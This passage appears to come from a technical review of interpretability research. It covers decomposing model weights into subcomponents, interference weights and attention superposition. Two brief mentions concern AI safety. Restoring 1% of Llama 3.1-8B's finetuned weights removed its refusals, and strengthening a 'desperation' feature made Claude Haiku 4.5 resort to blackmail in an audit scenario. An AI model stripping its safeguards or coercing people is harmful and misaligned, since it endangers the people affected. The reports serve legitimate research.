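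Their own method, published in June 2025, uses rank-one subcomponents and tests importance by removal. The causal importance $g$ of a subcomponent is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how necessary it is on a given input. A second network learns to predict it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\, r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays fully on. With $g = 0$ the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and with $g = 0.4$ any value from 0.4 to 1. The masked network has to match the original network's output, while a penalty pushes all the importances towards zero. An importance stays high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

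The method has been tested on small networks with known mechanisms. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, it recovered the weights for each feature almost exactly. The earlier attribution-based method found the right directions but made the weights about 10% too small. With a 2-by-2 identity matrix inserted into the middle of the network, the method used two of its 20 available subcomponents to rebuild that matrix, the fewest possible. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons. In that network's input matrix, the method found one subcomponent for each function.

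### Two facts in GPT-2

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted stochastic decomposition to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Whether a subcomponent matters at one token can depend on other tokens, so they added a small attention layer to the network that predicts importance. They first decomposed a toy induction-head model with two layers and one head per layer. Five of its six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any one of 128 tokens.

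They then decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP, two were specific to the basketball sentence, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was specific to the golf sentence, on "Woods". Suppressing these subcomponents' directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and affected other facts far less. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

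However, training on so few sentences can produce a decomposition that reproduces the model's output without computing it the way the model does. Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to these two texts, so the decomposition can use them to write "golf" directly into the last layer. Christensen and Smith made this harder by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time.

### Searching for the most damaging masks

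Random masks rarely include the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that made predictions worse than chance. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, adds such a search to training. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the masks to change the output as much as possible, and the subcomponents learn to withstand it. The method has five losses:

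| loss | what it penalizes | criterion |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | changes in output under the most damaging masks found | removable in any combination |
| stochastic reconstruction | changes in output under random masks | removable in any combination |
| importance minimality | total causal importance | few needed per input |
| frequency minimality | importance concentrated in often-used subcomponents | simple |
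| leftover size | the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | add up to the weights |

VPD keeps that difference as an extra piece for each matrix and gives it an importance of zero, so the network has to work with or without that piece.

The frequency loss is there because a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. The researchers had seen subcomponents that did one job when the input pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. If a subcomponent's importance is always 0 or 1 and it is important at $n$ positions in a batch of text, this loss is proportional to

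$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

A subcomponent that is important at six positions incurs a penalty of 16.8. Splitting it into two that are important at three positions each lowers the penalty to a total of 12 and leaves the importance loss unchanged. If all six positions use the same mechanism, the reconstruction losses discourage the split, as they do with the lookup table.

An unlimited search for damaging masks would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each add a little interference to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Keeping a random half typically leaves an error of about 0.05, but removing exactly the negative ones leaves 0.5. This interference, like interference weights, comes from sharing limited dimensions. To keep the search from finding masks that make it add up this way, VPD's evaluation uses the same masking choices for every text in a batch.

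Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It also reads the whole text, including later tokens. The subcomponents are simple, but nobody has explained the network that predicts when each one matters.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the embeddings. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but did not split the embeddings. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 remained live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average position used 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

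To find out how much of the model's ability these pieces contain, the researchers measured its prediction loss under several kinds of mask, always without the leftover pieces. They also estimated recovered compute, the share of the original training after which the model itself had reached the same loss:

| subcomponents kept | loss | recovered compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
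| all | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model runs with only the supposedly necessary pieces, its perplexity is about 26% higher than normal, and it predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The only figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of to compare with that 12% is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced every layer, but in a far smaller model.

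They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active pieces. This held whether they counted pieces per matrix, pieces per MLP or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. One set of transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

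The transcoders did well only under the conditions they had trained for. Some had trained on clean inputs from the original model, and others on inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Swapping the conditions raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 for the first group and 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. The increase for VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions. Some of the transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the output without describing the MLPs.

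### More capacity, the same number of pieces

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, called feature splitting. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the standard number of available subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed live each time, by the count used for this test, whereas the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

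In a small transcoder that replaced one layer at a time, 57% of the features wrote in a similar direction to more than one feature in a dictionary eight times larger. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run wrote in a similar direction to more than one subcomponent in the largest run.

The pieces differ between training runs, even though their number is stable. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 when they covered one layer each and 0.61 when their features wrote to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the label on a subcomponent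 describes part of one possible decomposition, and another run might divide the same computation differently.

### Attention scores as pairs of subcomponents

VPD applies to attention in the same way as to MLPs. Let query subcomponent $a$ read $v_a$ and write $u_a$, and let key subcomponent $c$ read $v'_c$ and write $u'_c$. Substituting both sums into the formula for the attention score, with RoPE's rotation $R$ between query and key, gives

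$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,c} \left(v_a^T x_i\right) \left(u_a^T R^{\,j-i} u'_c\right) \left(v_c'^T x_j\right)$$

The first factor measures how active the query subcomponent is, and the last measures how active the key subcomponent is. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and has a separate value for each head and distance. The sum is approximate only because it omits the leftover pieces. This method resembles QK attribution but needs no feature dictionary and has far fewer terms. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so each head has 720 pairs.

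One of these pairs produces most of the layer's previous-token behavior. Its query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and its key subcomponent at 99.8%, so the pair responds to almost any text. Its middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but the pair has a similar effect in several other heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this behavior.

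VPD's penalty on importance favors subcomponents that span heads. The query matrix contains the weights of all six heads, so if several heads read the same direction, a single subcomponent can cover them all and incur a smaller penalty than one subcomponent per head. The removal experiment is better evidence, since it shows that the heads depend on a shared input direction. The heads don't all do the same job, though. Their OV matrices mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so together they can probably carry more information from the previous token than one head could.

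The same query subcomponent takes part in a second behavior when it pairs with a different key subcomponent, one for punctuation, brackets and line breaks that is important at 16% of positions. This pair raises attention to earlier boundaries, mostly at longer distances. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, and others only to recent ones.

### Active but unimportant

A third behavior in this layer depends more on which words appear. One query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in one head and less strongly in a second.

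The query subcomponent is also strongly active on the verb in "he was", but its causal importance there is usually zero because its effect on the attention score also depends on the key activity. If its activity on the verb is 4, the middle factor is 0.5, and an earlier "it" has a key activity of 3, the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the score. If the text contains no matching word, the key activity is zero, so the pair adds nothing and removing the query subcomponent has no effect, however active it is.

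This subcomponent's causal importance shows that the model uses it for particular combinations of words, although its activity alone would suggest that it detects linking verbs. It detects these combinations crudely, since it can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A graph that looks too simple

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced connections between subcomponents through the whole model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they optimized a new set of importances for this one word, first with adversarial masks, which gave a graph of 150 subcomponents, and then without, which gave a graph of only six.

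The six subcomponents form two plausible paths. One carries information about women from "princess" to "lost" through the fourth layer's attention, and the other detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. When the researchers kept only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks, which partly restored other subcomponents. The small graph leaves out the computations that favor other words and whatever normally suppresses them. Under the same masks, the larger graph gave a probability of 0.443, compared with the original 0.586.

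On another prompt, the model has to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. With every subcomponent outside the graph switched off, removing the ones that correspond to that attention output had no effect. Under adversarial masks, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021. Testing the graph only with everything else switched off would therefore have hidden a step that the prediction depends on. The researchers expect the same problem wherever people look for a small circuit this way.

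Even the larger graphs are incomplete explanations. Each connection is one number that estimates how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this prompt. The estimate comes from a gradient, which can be misleading when, for example, a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. The graph doesn't include the function that turns the earlier activity into the later activity, so nobody could compute the model's answer from the graph alone.

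This gap is largest in the MLPs, where many subcomponents can affect the same neuron before its activation function. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Many of the large overlaps were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost everything. This pattern may make it easier to find the missing functions, which the estimate doesn't identify.

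### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of the mechanism, changing what it writes should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. The researchers tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces (":o"). They left its read direction unchanged because a colon has many other uses.

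The manual edit worked, but LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix, did better with enough examples. Each LoRA was trained both to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to keep the model's predictions on the surrounding text the same. With 10 examples, LoRA changed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on text in general more. With 947 examples, it changed both less than the manual edit did.

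The researchers also chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so this is a favorable case. The edit supports their account of what the subcomponent does. Editing this way probably has a practical advantage only when good training examples are scarce or someone needs to understand the change.

### How long the decomposition withstands a search

The third criterion applies to every combination of unneeded pieces, but no one can test them all. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the output changed as they gave the search for damaging masks more steps. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

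| search steps | divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has therefore found supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal makes the model much worse than uniform guessing. A causal importance of zero means that the tests used in training did not show that the subcomponent was needed, and a longer search may show that it is.

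It is unclear how much of this matters, because even a valid decomposition would fail an unlimited search. Bushnaq and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by the removals people would realistically make and the texts on which they would make them. Under that standard, someone who removes a group of subcomponents to erase a skill would need to test that group on varied text, because the results above don't guarantee that the edit is safe.

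### Decomposing only what one wants to explain

Applying VPD to the largest language models would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by explaining only what the model does on a chosen set of inputs. Running the usual method on those inputs alone isn't enough, because activations on a narrow set of texts cover only some directions in activation space, which leaves the subcomponents unconstrained in the other directions. Removing a subcomponent could then have unpredictable effects on other text.

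The method therefore trains on the chosen texts and ordinary text together, and gives each matrix a catch-all piece of unlimited rank. This piece stays fully on for ordinary text, but the search can remove it on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents must be able to do the matrix's computation there without it.

Using the same four-layer model and about 7% of the computing power, they extracted 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. A model with only these subcomponents behaved roughly like the original on CSS (divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages (2 or more). Some subcomponents were very specific. For example, one was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it worsened only the model's predictions for CSS.

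Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The model correctly completes the conventional Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had never rewarded the subcomponents for being interchangeable, so the swap is stronger evidence than another removal test.

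When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, every subcomponent they removed had large side effects on other text. The earlier GPT-2 result also came from two sentences, so its edits may have similar side effects. Christensen and Smith used different losses and checked their edits on 100 other facts, but not on text in general. Editing short memorized phrases is an easy test of the targeted method, and if a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the method's catch-all may absorb some of them.

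### Tying the pieces to features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) question whether VPD's pieces remain interpretable in larger models. In September 2026 they tested it on a single matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used an intruder test, in which a language model sees four examples where a subcomponent is active and one from a different subcomponent, and has to pick the odd one out. VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues had run their own version of the test on the four-layer model and found that VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once they ignored importances below 0.1.

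Cao and colleagues attribute the failure partly to training on the model's final output, since the training signal has to pass back through many layers. Their alternative, ASPD, trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. It also pairs each subcomponent with one feature of a sparse dictionary learned at the same time, and switches the subcomponent on only when that feature is active. ASPD scored 0.62 on the same test. Its subcomponents also overlapped much less in the tokens on which they were active (0.03, compared with 0.44 for VPD). Training VPD on the matrix's output as well improved it, but ASPD still did better.

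Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to models as large as Qwen-3-8B but decomposed only one matrix per model for their main comparison. ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements: that the pieces add up to the weights, and that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. They dropped these because the corresponding losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without these requirements, nothing in the training stops ASPD from learning a lookup table or splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. ASPD's pieces are therefore closer to dictionary features, which is part of why they are easier to label.

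## Which connections between features do real work?

Dictionary features and weight subcomponents both read from and write to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate how strongly any one of them affects any later one. Suppose feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ into the stream and a later feature $t$ reads the direction $e_t$. The virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is

$$V_{ts} = e_t^T d_s$$

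When feature $s$ has activity $f_s$, it adds $f_s V_{ts}$ directly to the input of feature $t$. The virtual weight $V_{ts}$ is the same on every text, so a table of virtual weights could describe a model in general, whereas an attribution graph describes what the model did on one prompt.

But almost no entry in such a table would be zero. In a stream with 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.06, and the largest among 17 million random pairs would be about 0.3. Some unrelated features will therefore have large virtual weights between them, even if they never occur in the same text. Anyone trying to understand a model from its weights has to distinguish these interference weights from the useful ones.

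### Five features in two dimensions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, returned to the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The matrix $W^T W$ holds the virtual weights from each feature to each output. Each feature should reach only its own output, so the ideal matrix is the identity, which is possible with enough dimensions.

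Five features in two dimensions can settle at equal angles, like the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to its two neighbors (the cosine of 72°) and −0.81 to the other two (the cosine of 144°). With a bias of −0.31, the outputs are

| output | weight from feature 1 | feature 1 alone | features 1 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
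| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, removing its weight of −0.81 to output 3 would change nothing. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the same weight contributes to an error. Both of their outputs fall to zero, and output 2 becomes active although feature 2 is absent. This arrangement causes few errors if the two features rarely occur together.

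Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define interference. One compares the weights with those of an ideal network that has enough dimensions. The other removes each virtual weight and checks whether the loss rises, which doesn't require knowing the ideal network. They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were large in both networks in a pair, while the interference weights were unrelated.

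In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random circuit to imitate, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues call all of this very preliminary. They think someone checking a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't sure. One hypothesis is that these weights cause some adversarial examples.

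### A tiny transformer with 331 million connections

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They left out layer normalization so that every path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back at each token to keep the model's output unchanged.

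The model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and gives a score to each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next. Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights:

| from | to | number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | next-token scores | 21.0 |
| inputs | features | 21.0 |
| features | next-token scores | 16.8 |
| inputs, through each head's OV matrix | next-token scores | 83.9 |
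| inputs, through each head's OV matrix | features | 83.9 |
| pairs of inputs | each head's attention scores | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but none of its three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The current token, "IN", has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

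### Measuring what a weight does

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each next-token score, and $p$ lists the model's probabilities for those tokens. $\text{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of $a$ when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and the formula averages it over many texts. The result approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

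For a weight $w$ that leads from a source with activity $s$ to the score of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

Suppose "IN" has a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.00001 and a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2. At one occurrence of "IN", the first weight has a score of 0.00008 and the second has a score of 0.08. The second weight is a quarter of the size of the first, but its score is a thousand times as high. The first weight boosts a token that other paths have already made very unlikely.

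Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight to the score of token $j$, the change at one position is

$$\log\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.2$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 where $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.135 everywhere else, so the weight helps overall if $j$ comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the weight between them makes the prediction worse every time "IN" occurs.

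A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether it helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute to measure only for weights that lead directly to the next-token scores, so they used random samples for the model as a whole.

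### When the largest weights mislead

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first, "E" came second, and the top entries were all plausible continuations in capitals.

For other units, the largest weights are a good guide to which connections matter. For example, one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights to tokens such as "European". Sorting the connections by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

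Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always remove the interference either. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves those tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the most effective ones.

Their most complicated example is a feature that is active on line breaks in repeated declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive inputs come from position, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, so the large direct inputs overstate how much it depends on a token's position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small.

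Effectiveness instead identified the negative weights from other whitespace tokens as important. Line breaks and other whitespace both attend to code tokens such as "public", which gives the feature similar input in both cases. The feature detects line breaks because the direct path suppresses it on other whitespace. Suppose attention adds 5 and the feature needs 4 to activate. A line break has a direct weight near zero, so the feature activates. A tab has a direct weight of −3, which lowers the total to 2, so the feature stays off. For weights that lead to a feature, the researchers compute the feature's activity with and without the weight, so the measure also captures weights that keep a feature off.

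### How many weights can go?

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), removing 70% raised it by 0.011, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070. The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for giving every token the same probability, so an increase of 0.070 is only 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more.

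Removing 99% of the virtual weights still left about as many as the original model has parameters, and it made the model's predictions much worse. This pruning also can't be applied to the original model, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that other virtual weights share.

The large majority of the most effective weights are helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss.

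In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. Helpful weights were only slightly more common than harmful ones, but their total helpfulness was about 13 times the total harm. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%.

In the whole model, 2.43% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters, and this transformer has only one layer. Finding those 8 million would also require computing the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many at once could have a different effect.

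### The same rule with fewer weights

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units, or basis, and suspect that ranking the weights better would not make the model much sparser. Suppose the model has learned that a token that ends a word usually precedes one that begins a new word. If the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens of each type, a table that maps tokens directly to tokens needs a million weights to express this rule. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "a new word begins", the rule needs only 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 1,000 out of the second. All million weights in the table are helpful, so no filter should remove them.

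The units in their model were probably imperfect too. Several transcoder features responded to unrelated things, and the four heads may each have performed several functions. Parameter decomposition would give different units, but the researchers expect similar interference between subcomponents.

A filter can learn to rank all the parts together instead of scoring each weight separately. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do this in *Matryoshka Attribution*. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of parts, favoring those with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. They also used it to rank the changes that finetuning, a later stage of training, had made to the weights of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed the model's refusals while maintaining its capabilities. But even an ideal filter would have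 to keep the million weights in the example above.

### Weighting connections by what occurs together

Turner and colleagues doubt that their measures will scale to the largest models, so they recommend developing cheaper ones. Two already exist from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a virtual weight by the source feature's average activity, counting only the positions where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to positions where the target is more active:

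$$\text{ERA} = V_{ts}\; \mathbb{E}\left[f_s\, \mathbf{1}(f_t > 0)\right], \qquad \text{TWERA} = V_{ts}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(f_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 2 to the target but is never active when the target is. Another has a virtual weight of 0.5 and an average activity of 3 when the target is active. Their TWERA values are 0 and 1.5, so the source with the smaller weight ranks first.

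These measures can miss inhibition. If a source always keeps its target off, the two are never active together and both measures are zero, however important the connection is. The whitespace tokens that suppress the line-break feature would therefore rank low. A tiny virtual weight can also rank high just because its two features often occur together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the texts used to compute it, so it doesn't describe the weights alone.

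Still, TWERA can distinguish features that look alike. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the color of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The first feature's strongest connections by TWERA led to features for naming colors, and the second's led to features for the numerical color codes used on web pages. When the researchers then asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

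They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the feature that affected the answer first, and random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw the texts on which each feature was most active, and 0.381 when it also saw the TWERA connections. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.355. This is a modest improvement on a small test.

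The same approach helped in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. It was also the only feature that made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers strengthened it.

### A feature's role in the next attention layer

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng use the weights alone to identify a feature's roles. They multiply the direction a feature reads by the token embeddings to find which tokens activate it, and the direction it writes by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens it promotes. They also pass the direction it writes through the query and key weights of every head in the next layer.

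For each head, this gives an attention potential for every pair of features. Liu and Deng then apply the softmax over all features at once, as if each were a token. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten key features. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

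| model | query specialists | key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

The low figures for Llama don't show that its features matter less for attention. Its dictionary has twice as many features as Gemma-2-9B's, so each feature competes with more features. A larger dictionary may also split one concept between several features, each with only part of the original potential.

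In both Gemma models, the share of specialists rose and fell every two layers, which matches how these models alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate, and its features showed no such pattern. In most Gemma layers, features that promoted a clear group of related tokens had weaker attention potentials than other features. Labels based on tokens may therefore be least useful for describing the features that most affect attention.

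To test these roles, Liu and Deng removed single features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama while the models processed text. They paired each query specialist or key hub with a feature of similar strength that was active at the same position but had neither role. Removing the query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more than removing the paired feature in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and the change was typically about 100 times as large. Removing the key hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, though it usually changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.1 percentage points.

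The simulated competition is much less realistic. On real text, only a few hundred features might be active, and each token's key combines several of them. The formula also leaves out RoPE's rotation, so it gives the potentials only at distance zero. Liu and Deng use no text to find the roles, so a feature can qualify as a query specialist through ten key features that never occur in the same text as it. Their tests remove the whole feature, which confirms that it affects attention in that head, but not that the model uses any particular one of the ten connections.

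## Can attention and weights be rebuilt in a form that is easier to read?

In an ordinary transformer, almost every feature has some connection to almost every other, and a single attention head often follows several rules. Researchers can build something simpler to describe, either by training a substitute for the attention layers and leaving the original model unchanged, or by changing the model itself, as the conversion to bilinear layers did for MLPs.

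### Computations that several heads share

Explaining heads one at a time works badly if a computation runs through several of them at once. Suppose two heads attend to three tokens as follows:

| | start marker | name | comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **head A** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **head B** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **A minus B** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A feature is equally active on the name and the comma but inactive on the start marker. If head A adds this feature to the residual stream and head B subtracts it, the comma's contributions cancel and only the name's remains. Neither head alone picks out the name. Researchers call this attention superposition.

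Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, used multi-token transcoders to look for it. Each feature of such a transcoder reads one direction at the source position, writes one at the destination, and has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. If feature $a$ has activity $f_a(j)$ at position $j$ and gives head $h$ the weight $\ell_{ah}$, it adds this to the output at position $i$:

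$$d_a \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell_{ah}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_a(j)$$

The weights can be negative, as in the example. The mixture also includes an artificial head in which every position attends only to itself, so a feature can act like an MLP.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained versions in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Computations may also span layers, since a single dictionary for the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

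Many of the transcoder's features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which may let them detect changes between adjacent tokens. Features for induction used nearly identical mixtures of attention heads, made up mainly of the known induction heads.

Jermyn and colleagues compare the errors of different versions but don't report how much error the full transcoders left. That error was large enough that Kamath and colleagues later chose another method for their attribution graphs. The transcoders also take the original attention patterns as given, so they can show what moves between two positions but not why a head attended from one to the other.

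To explain the patterns too, the team tried to rebuild attention scores from features that each pair one query direction with one key direction. They struggled to bring the normalized error down to about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. However many features they allowed, about 1,000 accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and all of these performed induction, for example on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. The team suspects that one query direction and one key direction per feature aren't enough.

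### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

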